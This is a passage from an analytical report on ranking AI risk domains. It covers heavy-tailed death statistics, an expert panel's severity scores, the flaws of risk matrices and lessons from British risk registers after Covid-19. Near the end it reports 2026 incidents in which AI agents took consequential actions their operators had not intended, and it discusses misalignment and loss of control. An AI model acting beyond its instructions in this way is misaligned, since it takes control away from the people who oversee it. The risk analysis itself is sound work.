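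The average is open to dispute because it depends on pandemics that nobody has observed. An earlier estimate by Victoria Fan and colleagues, reported in Infection Control Today's *Pandemic risk*, was about 700,000 deaths a year. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), a critique from the University of Leeds, argues that a model behind such estimates inflates the risk by including pandemics larger than any reported in modern history. It also objects to counting deaths without considering how many years of life the victims lost.

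The complaint about unprecedented pandemics is weaker than it sounds, because with a tail this heavy we should expect to go a few decades without a very large pandemic. Madhav and colleagues point out that small samples often make a tail look lighter than it is. But the critics are right that the simulation's assumptions, not observed deaths, determine most of the 2.5 million. Madhav and colleagues also note that in a massive pandemic, governments might respond far more forcefully than the model assumes, or society might collapse.

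### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman's *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change* (2009) applies the same mathematics to disasters whose probabilities depend on quantities that scientists know only roughly, such as how much the planet warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide. Allowing for every value such a quantity might have gives a heavier tail than assuming a single value. If the damage can also grow without limit, the expected loss may be infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

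Suppose each step towards a worse outcome is half as likely as the one before but does twice as much damage. Every step then adds the same amount to the expected loss, and with endlessly many steps the total is infinite. If the worst possible outcome is at step 30, the total is 30 times the contribution of one step. An analyst who puts it at step 60 gets twice that total, and no one can tell from evidence about ordinary events which number is right.

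In a ranking by expected harm, a domain with an infinite expected loss would rank above every domain with a finite one, however unlikely its disasters were. Two domains with infinite expected losses could not be ranked against each other.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but found that the theorem holds only under special conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Besides a heavy tail, it requires that the value a society places on what it stands to lose grow without limit as its consumption approaches zero, so that it would give up almost anything to remove a tiny chance of ruin. Weitzman responded that his mathematical form was somewhat arbitrary, but argued that other forms have roughly similar implications. He repeated in a 2011 article that he cared far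 more about the basic ideas than about the technical details.

Nordhaus has the stronger argument when harm is measured in deaths, because deaths can't exceed the world's population. People who value the future generations that extinction would prevent may want a much higher limit, or none. Weitzman's practical concern applies either way, because even a finite average can depend mainly on the largest harm the analyst chooses to include.

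Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, goes further and advises against basing risk management on the expected average when the tail exponent is below 1, unless there is a real reason to treat the case as different. That would rule out using expected harm for pandemics. This seems too strict for a ranking, which requires only the order of the domains. An average that could be wrong by a factor of five can still settle the order if the next domain's average is a hundred times smaller.

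### Whether past tails describe AI-enabled harm

AI-enabled attacks have no long record from which to estimate a tail exponent, so the obvious option is to borrow one from terrorism or natural epidemics, and the choice of exponent can reverse a ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied at least 1,200 added deaths a year, assuming that each epidemic killed only 100,000 people. If death tolls above 100,000 followed a tail with *a* = 0.7, up to 8 billion, the average epidemic would kill about 6.7 million people, and the same survey answers would imply about 80,000 added deaths a year. Valued at $8 million each, those deaths would amount to about $640 billion a year, more than the central estimate for the cost of all cybercrime.

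Borrowing assumes that the process behind the events stays the same. Clauset and Woodard warn that this is unlikely in the long run, because technology, population and politics change. Other researchers made similar objections when a statistics journal published their paper. Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that they questioned how best to model rare events and whether terrorist attacks are independent of one another. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) also criticises predicting rare events from past history alone.

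AI could increase the number of attacks without making each one more likely to kill many people. Similarly, deadly terrorist attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the fraction that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%. If AI tripled the number of attacks in the same way, expected deaths would triple, but the share from extreme events would not change.

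AI could also make the tail heavier. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes one explanation for the power law in terrorism, which Clauset and colleagues proposed. States and terrorists compete over which planned attacks are carried out, and more ambitious plans are less likely to survive. In this model, the tail exponent depends only on how fast plans grow and how fast states stop them. If states stop 62% of plans in the time it takes a plan to double its potential death toll, the exponent is 1.4. If AI helped plotters enough that states stopped only half in that time, the exponent would fall to 1, the point at which the uncapped average death toll becomes infinite. AI that helped states detect plots would raise the exponent.

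The other explanation is that terrorist cells merge and break up until their sizes follow a power law. It assumes that the severity of an attack depends on the size of the cell behind it. AI could break that link by letting a few people do what once took a large organisation. Evaluators would then learn little from the exponent fitted to past attacks.

The historical tail for epidemics may be too heavy, because most of the deadliest cases came before modern medicine. But it could also be too light, because natural pathogens did not evolve to kill as many people as possible, and someone designing a pathogen might aim for that. Madhav and colleagues leave deliberate and accidental releases out of their model because these depend on the aims and abilities of terrorist groups and on safety practices in individual laboratories. A tail exponent from natural epidemics is a reasonable starting point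 for AI-enabled biological attacks, but evaluators should also try values well above and below it.

### When the two rankings agree

A domain may not rank first by expected harm even if extreme events make up all of that harm, as with the invented Domain C. A domain's expected harm in a year is the number of events per year multiplied by the average harm per event. The tail exponent and the cap affect only the average harm per event.

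The table gives average deaths per event for a minimum of 1,000 deaths, leaving out tolls above the cap.

| Tail exponent | Cap of 800 million deaths | Cap of 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135,000 | 270,000 |
| 1.1 | 8,200 | 8,800 |
| 1.4 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 2.4 | 1,700 | 1,700 |

At a tail exponent of 1.4 or above, a tenfold larger worst case adds almost nothing to expected harm, so the two rankings can agree only by coincidence. At an exponent of 0.7, the same increase doubles expected harm, which makes the rankings more likely to agree. Even then, a domain whose worst case is ten times smaller has the same expected harm if its events are twice as frequent.

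Whether the two rules agree also depends on how often events occur. In Clauset and Woodard's middle forecast, terrorists carry out 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and about 165 of them kill at least ten people. At an average of 35 deaths each, those 165 attacks kill roughly 5,800 people a year. A pandemic-class domain with an exponent of 0.7, a minimum of 1,000 deaths and a cap of 8 billion would exceed that total in expected deaths if it produced an event more often than about once in 47 years. Both rules would then rank it above terrorism. If its events were rarer but still plausible, only the worst-case rule would rank it above terrorism. With an exponent of 1.1, it would need about two events every three years to exceed terrorism's expected harm.

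The rankings therefore match when the domain with the largest possible disaster also has a tail exponent below about 1 and a high enough event rate. They differ when that domain's exponent is well above 1, when its events are very rare, or when some other domain causes steady, large-scale harm.

Heavy tails also make the worst-case rule hard to apply. With an exponent of 0.7 and a minimum of 1,000 deaths, the worst case is about 19 million deaths if the plausibility threshold is 1 in 1,000 events, and about 520 million if it is 1 in 10,000. With an exponent of 2.4, the same change in threshold multiplies the worst case by only 2.6. If an evaluator turns to worst cases because the average is too uncertain, the answer in the domains with the heaviest tails will depend just as much on where the threshold is set.

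## Scoring domains with an expert panel

Evaluators can rank many domains at once by asking a panel of experts to score them all on one scale. Saeri and colleagues did this for 24 AI risks, surveying 272 experts from 37 countries. Different ways of summarising the answers produce different rankings, and the main ranking is not based on expected harm.

### How the panel worked

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

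For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. These are two of the ten kinds of harm on the scale:

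| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

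The other eight include environmental damage, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level any of those harms reached.

Experts scored only the risks they said they knew about. Thirty-four experts qualified to score environmental harm and 163 qualified to score lack of transparency, so a comparison between two risks partly reflects who scored each one.

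### Different rankings from the same answers

The main ranking uses mean severity, which is the average of the level numbers weighted by their probabilities. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of level 1, 30% of level 2, 30% of level 3, 15% of level 4 and 5% of level 5:

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.15 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 5 = 2.55$$

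These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

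"Competitive dynamics" means a race between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own goals.

The first three risks tie on mean severity, but their chances of catastrophe differ by almost five percentage points. The project's online tool, MIT's *Severity Rankings*, sorts by chance of catastrophe unless the user switches to mean severity. The default order puts power centralization ahead of competitive dynamics and false information seventh at best. AI misalignment, where a system acts against human goals, has about a 17% chance of catastrophe and governance failure has about 14%, yet neither is in the top five by mean severity.

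The order changes again in the scenario with mitigations. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls by 10 percentage points to 7%, while environmental harm is still at 12%, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralization is at 11%, as is inequality and unemployment, which is also not in the table.

Saeri and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their data whether a risk's figure fell a long way because the risk is easy to reduce or because the figure started higher and had more room to fall. They also kept the description of the mitigations short, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

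Finally, all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and surveillance at 22.1%. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th by concern but 20th by mean severity, perhaps because some risks come to mind more easily or because the severity scale misses part of what worries people.

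### Why mean severity is not expected harm

Mean severity treats each step on the scale as equally large. Moving from level 2 to 3 adds one point, as does moving from level 4 to 5. But the first step raises physical harm from no deaths to at most 99, while the second raises it to more than a million.

Suppose one domain is certain to cause level 3 harm, and another has an 80% chance of level 2 and a 20% chance of level 5. If the harm is physical, they compare as follows:

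| Domain | Mean severity | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to reach level 3 | 3.0 | At most 99 |
| 80% level 2, 20% level 5 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 | At least 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 200,000 |

The second domain ranks lower on mean severity even though its expected deaths are at least 2,000 times higher. A single domain's score has the same problem. In MIT FutureTech's example, level 3 contributes 0.9 of the 2.55 points and level 5 only 0.25, yet level 3 accounts for at most 30 expected deaths and level 5 for at least 50,000.

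The numbers 1 to 5 are only labels for ordered categories. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains this with the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. An ordinal scale shows which of two items is higher but not by how much, so adding or multiplying its values has no defined meaning. Any other increasing set of numbers would label the categories just as well. If "catastrophic" were 8 instead of 5, the second domain would score 3.2 and rank above the first.

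Ranking by the chance of catastrophe avoids averaging the labels, but it doesn't measure expected harm either. It ignores everything below level 5 and counts an event that kills 2 million people the same as one that kills 2 billion. Suppose two domains each have a 20% chance of an event that kills more than a million people, and no event can kill more than 8 billion. If the first domain has a tail exponent of 1.4, such an event would kill about 3.4 million people on average. If the second has an exponent of 0.7, the average would be about 32 million. The two domains would rank equally on chance of catastrophe, even though expected deaths from these events would be about nine times higher in the second.

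### Cox's analysis of risk matrices

Risk analysts have had a similar argument about risk matrices. A risk matrix is a table that sorts risks into categories of frequency and severity and gives each combination a priority, such as low, medium or high. Companies and public bodies use them widely, and the British government plots its national risks on one.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because choosing a category requires judgement.

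Krisper repeats an example from Cox about fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably count as frequent. The small spills have negligible severity, so they get medium priority, while the weekly spill gets high priority. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the weekly spill.

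Matrices do worst when the more severe hazards are also the less frequent ones. Cox found that they can then be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would give better decisions. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two always add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 as low, because both values are below 0.5. Its risk, frequency multiplied by severity, is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 gets a medium rating because its severity is high, but its risk is only 0.035.

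AI risk domains probably fit this pattern, since fraud happens every day and engineered pandemics have never happened. But the fault may matter less in practice than in theory. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The more severe infections were usually rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the matrix never put a real infection in a higher category than a riskier one. They found a reversal only after adding invented data points based on the same pattern. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions, not drive them.

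The AI panel's method has one advantage over a matrix. Its experts gave probabilities, which can be multiplied and added, so only severity relies on labels.

### Problems with the scores themselves

A better formula would not correct any bias in the experts' answers. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other respondents came through professional networks or a public form where experts could nominate themselves. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own field. They also note that experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

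The paper describes the panel's estimates as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. This only weakly supports the exact figures, because a tenfold error would turn 20% into 2%. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the ranking by chance of catastrophe would not change, but nothing suggests that the error is the same for every risk.

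The levels are also unequal across kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which counts as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The financial threshold is a bigger problem, because losses in a large economy can easily reach it. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if AI made society better off overall.

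Cybercrime shows the same difficulty. At the central estimate of $500 billion a year, it will cost $2.5 trillion over five years, so AI would have to account for only 4% of that to reach the catastrophic level. One expert wrote that cyberattacks already exceed that level, and another said the same of AI-assisted scams. Yet on average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. Some experts seem to have counted total harm, while others counted only added harm or thought mainly about deaths. Another expert asked whether the survey meant total or added harm, which the scale does not specify.

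Because the domains overlap, experts may also have counted the same deaths under several risks. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. Doing so would put the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 at about 85% or more.

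The experts' typical scores clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, which matters most for expected harm. An average of 20% could mean that every expert said 20%, or that a fifth said 100% and the rest said zero. The confidence intervals for the top five domains all overlap. These intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether the experts are right.

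### Findings that hold across the measures

Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization are in the top five by both mean severity and stated concern. They also have the three highest chances of catastrophe among the five risks in the table, all of which stay above 10% with mitigations. Their high ranks therefore don't depend on averaging the labels. This is reasonable evidence that AI risk specialists in late 2025 considered them among the most serious risks, though the agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people supplied all the answers.

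The panel can't say which of the three should come first, because the differences between them are too small and the first two share much of the same harm. The case for ranking false information and competitive dynamics highly is weaker, since their positions depend heavily on the measure or the scenario.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easy each risk would be to reduce, but they argue that power centralization comes largely from market structure, which is more a matter for competition policy and other laws than for AI companies' safety teams. Testing a model for hacking ability could reveal a danger before release, but no similar test would show how much economic power the model's owner will gain.

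The researchers have published the study's raw data, which may be its most useful product for ranking domains by expected harm. Evaluators can replace the labels 1 to 5 with estimated deaths or dollars and recalculate the ranking. They would still have to choose an average size for events in the open-ended top category.

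## Choosing the worst case to compare: lessons from national risk registers

The experts on that panel scored broad categories such as "weapons and cyberattacks", so two of them could picture different disasters while scoring the same risk. The British government instead writes down one specific bad event for each national risk and scores that event. It has used this method for about two decades, and the method failed badly once, in the preparations for a pandemic before Covid-19.

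### How the British register works

The government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it for businesses, charities and local planners. The current public version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. Officials produce it in six steps:

1. They ask experts inside and outside government what could go wrong, and make one department responsible for each risk.
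2. That department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes.
3. The department scores the scenario's impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. Under the 2023 method, described in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, each score reflects the scope, scale and duration of the harm.
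4. It estimates how likely the scenario is. For malicious risks such as cyberattacks it looks two years ahead, because those threats change quickly, and for all others it looks five years ahead.
5. Panels of experts from universities, industry, charities and local bodies challenge the results.
6. Officials plot each risk on a matrix, with five levels of impact and five of likelihood.

The register's likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. A future pandemic has a catastrophic impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%, which makes it one of the most serious risks in the register.

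The two time periods can make comparisons misleading. An attack with a 4% chance of happening in two years belongs in the 1–5% band. At the same yearly rate, its chance over five years would be about 10%, one band higher. Anyone comparing the likelihood of a cyberattack with that of an accident should first convert both to the same period.

The top impact level has no upper limit, like the AI panel's. The 2023 register defined catastrophic risks as those causing more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. Evaluators ranking by worst case need the death tolls in the scenarios as well as the scores, because two risks with the top score can have very different death tolls.

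### Why every scenario needs the same plausibility bar

A team that counts less likely scenarios as plausible can choose a larger disaster as its worst case. Two equally dangerous domains can therefore rank far apart if their teams use different plausibility thresholds, so every domain needs the same threshold.

The British government has set minimum probabilities for the risks it assesses. The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the 2014 and 2016 assessments excluded risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. In 2019 officials changed the threshold to 1 in 100,000 over one to two years, so the annual threshold stayed the same or fell by up to half. The invented Domain C, with a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000, would be included under both thresholds.

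These thresholds exclude scenarios that are too unlikely, but they don't stop a department from choosing one that is too mild. A flood that happens every ten years easily meets the threshold, though it is much less severe than the worst plausible flood. For a fair comparison, each department has to look for the most severe event that still meets the threshold.

### The missing coronavirus pandemic

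From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, British officials considered pandemic influenza the country's most serious emergency risk. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, they told him in a briefing that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year, based on the three pandemics of the 20th century. They put the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths.

A ranking by expected harm has to pair each scenario with its own probability. Multiplying the 3% annual probability of an influenza pandemic by the 750,000 deaths in the worst plausible one gives 22,500 expected deaths a year. That figure is too high because the 3% also covers mild pandemics.

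The assessments contained only one other scenario for infectious disease in people, an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza. The Inquiry sets out the assumptions in three successive assessments:

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | New disease: deaths | New disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
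| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The health department based the new-disease scenario on the 2002 and 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. Its expert advisers had called such an event "likely" but warned that they couldn't estimate likelihood or impact any further. The Inquiry considers relying on SARS alone a significant error, because this implied that only influenza could cause a pandemic. Covid-19, also caused by a coronavirus, killed about 51,000 people in the UK in its first six months, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). That is about 255 times the death toll in the 2019 scenario.

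Officials based the influenza scenario on a rare disaster, but based the scenario for a new disease on an outbreak their advisers thought likely. They also assumed that nothing would slow the spread of influenza, while basic contact tracing would bring the new disease under control. The gap between 820,000 deaths from influenza and 200 from the new disease therefore reflected how severe a version officials had chosen and how well they expected to respond, as well as how dangerous each disease was.

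This affected what the government prepared for. Officials treated the deaths in the influenza scenario as inevitable and planned mainly to cope with them. They gave too little thought to the testing, contact tracing and isolation that might stop a new disease at pandemic scale. From 2008 to 2019 the assessments also stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and is not satisfied that it existed.

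The Inquiry concluded that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable because there had already been outbreaks of SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases. It disagreed with witnesses who described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method for the government in 2021, advised against using likelihood as the main basis for setting priorities, because it is hard to estimate with confidence across all risks. It said decisions should depend instead on impact and on how well prepared the country is. The Inquiry and several former government scientific advisers agreed. Their position comes close to an argument for the worst-case rule.

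However, the Covid-19 failure is weak evidence for choosing that rule over expected harm. Influenza ranked above the new-disease scenario under both, and neither rule can rank a scenario that nobody has written. If officials had included a coronavirus pandemic that killed 100,000 people, a 0.2% yearly chance would have meant 200 expected deaths a year. The SARS-like outbreak would have had to happen every year to match that. Likelihood contributed to the mistake earlier, because experts saw influenza as the greatest pandemic threat and officials used it to represent all the others.

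Katharine Hammond, who directed the unit responsible for the assessments, told the Inquiry that the unit didn't realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. This is a fair objection to writing dozens of scenarios, but a less convincing one to adding the single scenario that would have filled the largest gap.

### What has changed since

The Inquiry recommended that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. It called for a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and for assessments that consider prevention, links between risks, long-term harms, vulnerable people and the country's actual ability to respond.

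The government had already changed its pandemic scenario in the 2022 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence. The new scenario doesn't assume a route of transmission. Half the population falls ill, and of those people, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die, or about 840,000 deaths. But the 2023 public register still based its scored scenario on an influenza-like illness, and the Cabinet Office listed other pathogens as "variations" of it.

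In a progress update, the UK government (2025) promised to review the whole method and consider how to make additional scenarios more prominent. It had also set up new expert panels and begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that starts from the country's ability to respond. According to the Cabinet Office's implementation report on *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission. The review was still under way, however, and any changes from it will take effect from 2027. More than six years after Covid-19 reached Britain, the main register therefore still has one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk.

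The UK Health Security Agency has moved faster in its own assessment, which has 21 scenarios and one variation. These include an influenza pandemic, a coronavirus pandemic with 100,000 deaths in its first year, and a contained outbreak of avian influenza with 500 deaths. A planner can now see that a new respiratory disease might cause either a small outbreak or a national disaster.

Adding scenarios can also create new distortions. The UKHSA acknowledges that it hasn't written a pandemic scenario for every kind of disease, which may skew the results towards respiratory infections. The scenarios still differ in what they assume about the response. In the coronavirus scenario a vaccine arrives after about three months, while in the influenza scenario the virus spreads before preventive measures can stop it.

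Before the pandemic, Scotland and Wales borrowed the UK government's scenarios without properly examining how their populations' health or poverty would change the harm. Scotland's only published risk assessment, from 2018, mostly just replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones, and Wales had no national register. The Cabinet Office reports that Wales now has a classified register that adapts the UK scenarios to Welsh conditions, and that Scotland is developing its own assessment. AI companies could make the same mistake by copying a competitor's list of threats, because a company that lets anyone download its models faces different worst cases from one that can monitor its users and cut them off.

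### How Britain assesses AI

The UK government separates acute risks from chronic ones. Acute risks are distinct events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuous problems that do damage over many years, such as climate change. The government classes AI as a chronic risk. None of the leading risks or new entries described in its guide to the 2026 register is an AI scenario in its own right.

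The UK government assesses chronic risks separately, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025, which covers 26 of them. It doesn't score their likelihood or impact, because officials judged that methods based on probability work less well for lasting problems that affect many systems at once. For each risk it describes the current evidence, possible futures and links to other risks. For AI, those links include cyberattacks, fraud and the design of biological weapons. Departments responsible for acute risks must then show how AI and other chronic risks could make those acute risks worse.

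This approach suits cyberattacks well. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). Restoring a ministry's computers takes much the same work whether or not the attackers used AI, so it makes sense to plan for both kinds of attack together.

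But the matrix may not show how much AI adds. If AI tripled the chance of an attack from 1.5% to 4.5%, the attack would stay in the 1–5% band and wouldn't move on the matrix. AI might raise the chances of cyberattacks, fraud and biological attacks this much all at once without changing any of their positions. Evaluators who want to rank AI's added harm need the probabilities with and without AI, which the bands don't give.

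Loss of control is harder to place because it is not simply a worse version of an existing emergency. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include it. The minister replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that the science department's AI risk register already includes loss-of-control scenarios, along with other AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. He gave no likelihood or impact scores for the loss-of-control scenarios, so his answer doesn't show where they would rank against a pandemic or a power failure.

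### Several scenarios for biological misuse

Evaluators of biological misuse could repeat the SARS mistake by writing only one scenario. If they imagine a novice using AI to recreate a known virus, they will test how much a model helps novices. They may not run the different test needed for a skilled group that uses AI to design something worse. They may also miss a small attack with a toxin that doesn't spread, which would be less deadly but perhaps more likely.

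Invented numbers show how much this could matter:

| Scenario | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin attack | 2% | 50 | 1 |
| Known virus | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 |
| Newly designed pathogen | 0.01% | 10 million | 1,000 |

Across all three scenarios, the domain has 1,101 expected deaths a year and a worst case of 10 million deaths. An evaluator who wrote only the middle scenario would underestimate expected harm by a factor of 11 and the worst case by a factor of 100, which could lower the domain's rank under either rule.

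Writing several scenarios for AI is feasible. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that the Government Office for Science produced five in 2026, although those describe possible futures for AI rather than disasters in one domain. Assessing scenarios takes more work, because each one needs its own experts and tests. A reasonable limit is to add a scenario only if it would lead evaluators to run a different test or recommend a different safeguard.

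### A plausibility bar for loss of control

The British threshold is a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, so an evaluator could exclude loss of control only if they were at least 99.995% sure it wouldn't happen in that time. Very few people could defend that much confidence. The AI risk panel put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2030 at about 17%. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, the risk is still above the British threshold.

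Deciding which version of the risk to score is harder. In September 2026 the AI minister told parliament about several incidents that summer in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators hadn't intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had all reported cases. These incidents are good evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, but they don't show how bad a loss of control could get, just as SARS didn't show how far a coronavirus could spread.

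A very low threshold for plausibility can also produce a tie, because some evaluators would accept human extinction as a plausible outcome of both loss of control and engineered pandemics. A higher threshold might separate the two, but only by relying on the probabilities that people dispute.

Every cut-off involves this trade-off, but evaluators can at least state theirs as a number, apply it to every domain over the same period, and say what safeguards they assume. They could also publish the ranking at two different cut-offs. Readers could then tell whether two teams disagree about AI or have just used different cut-offs.

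### Linked scenarios for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks can cause much more harm through their effects on other systems than through damage to computers. A national power failure can quickly disrupt water, communications and transport. In 2026 the government raised the impact score for a water supply failure to catastrophic, because further analysis found much larger effects on essential services than expected. It also added a cyberattack on water infrastructure as a new risk. An evaluator who counts only stolen money and repair costs would miss deaths in hospitals that lose power or water.

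Links also change how often disasters coincide. Suppose an attack on the power grid and an attack on hospitals each have a 1% chance per year. If they are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If one AI tool makes both possible, so that in half the years when one attack happens the other does too, the chance is 1 in 200, which is 50 times as high.

The response to an emergency can also do damage. Lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in Britain's economic output between February and April 2020, and the earlier risk assessments had not considered this. Similarly, shutting down a widely used AI model during an attack could interrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on it, and a scenario that leaves this out would understate the harm.

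The Inquiry concedes that working out how risks are connected may be difficult and take a lot of resources. The AI panel scored 24 risks, which form 276 possible pairs, so evaluators couldn't study every pair in detail. They could start with pairs in which one event makes the other much more likely. They would also need to avoid counting the same deaths in two domains.

### Slow harms such as fraud and unemployment

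Fraud and unemployment don't fit a method built around single events. If AI added $10 billion a year to fraud losses, no individual theft would come close to the catastrophic level. But the total over five years would be $50 billion, within the tens of billions of pounds that the 2023 register treated as catastrophic.

Britain assesses chronic risks separately, which keeps them from being overlooked, but without scores they can't be ranked against a cyberattack or a pandemic. Rankings by expected harm or by worst case can both include chronic risks if evaluators add up the harm over a fixed period, such as five years. Expected harm would be the average total for that period, and the worst case would be the largest plausible total. An evaluator could then compare five years of fraud with the chance of a pandemic in the same five years.

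Unemployment is harder to rank, because evaluators would have to subtract the benefit of any new jobs that AI creates. The UK government considers it uncertain how many jobs will be lost and how many will be created. Evaluators could give unemployment a range of possible ranks, because a single rank would suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

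## Ranking when no probability can be defended

Evaluators who can't give an exact probability can often give a range. For some AI harms, even the range is little better than a guess, because nothing like them has happened and nobody has a tested theory of how they would happen.

A single probability can hide how little evidence supports it. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares two 50:50 forecasts. A statistician makes one after flipping a coin a hundred times, and a pundit makes the other for a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Probability theory represents both in the same way, although the first comes from data and the second from ignorance. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. Under uncertainty, an evaluator can still use possibilistic reasoning,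 which means planning from what could happen without weighting it by how likely it is.

### Clarke's case and Furedi's charge

The sociologist Lee Clarke wants people to do more worst-case thinking. In the University of Chicago Press' *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says it is reasonable to worry about both the probability of a disaster and its consequences. Airline passengers fly because they know a crash is very unlikely, but they also know what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at 30,000 feet. He adds that people who buy life insurance don't expect to die that day, and nobody calls them irrational. According to *Worst Cases* (Clarke, 2005), worrying about unlikely events such as plane crashes is usually considered irrational because modern societies equate reason with probability.

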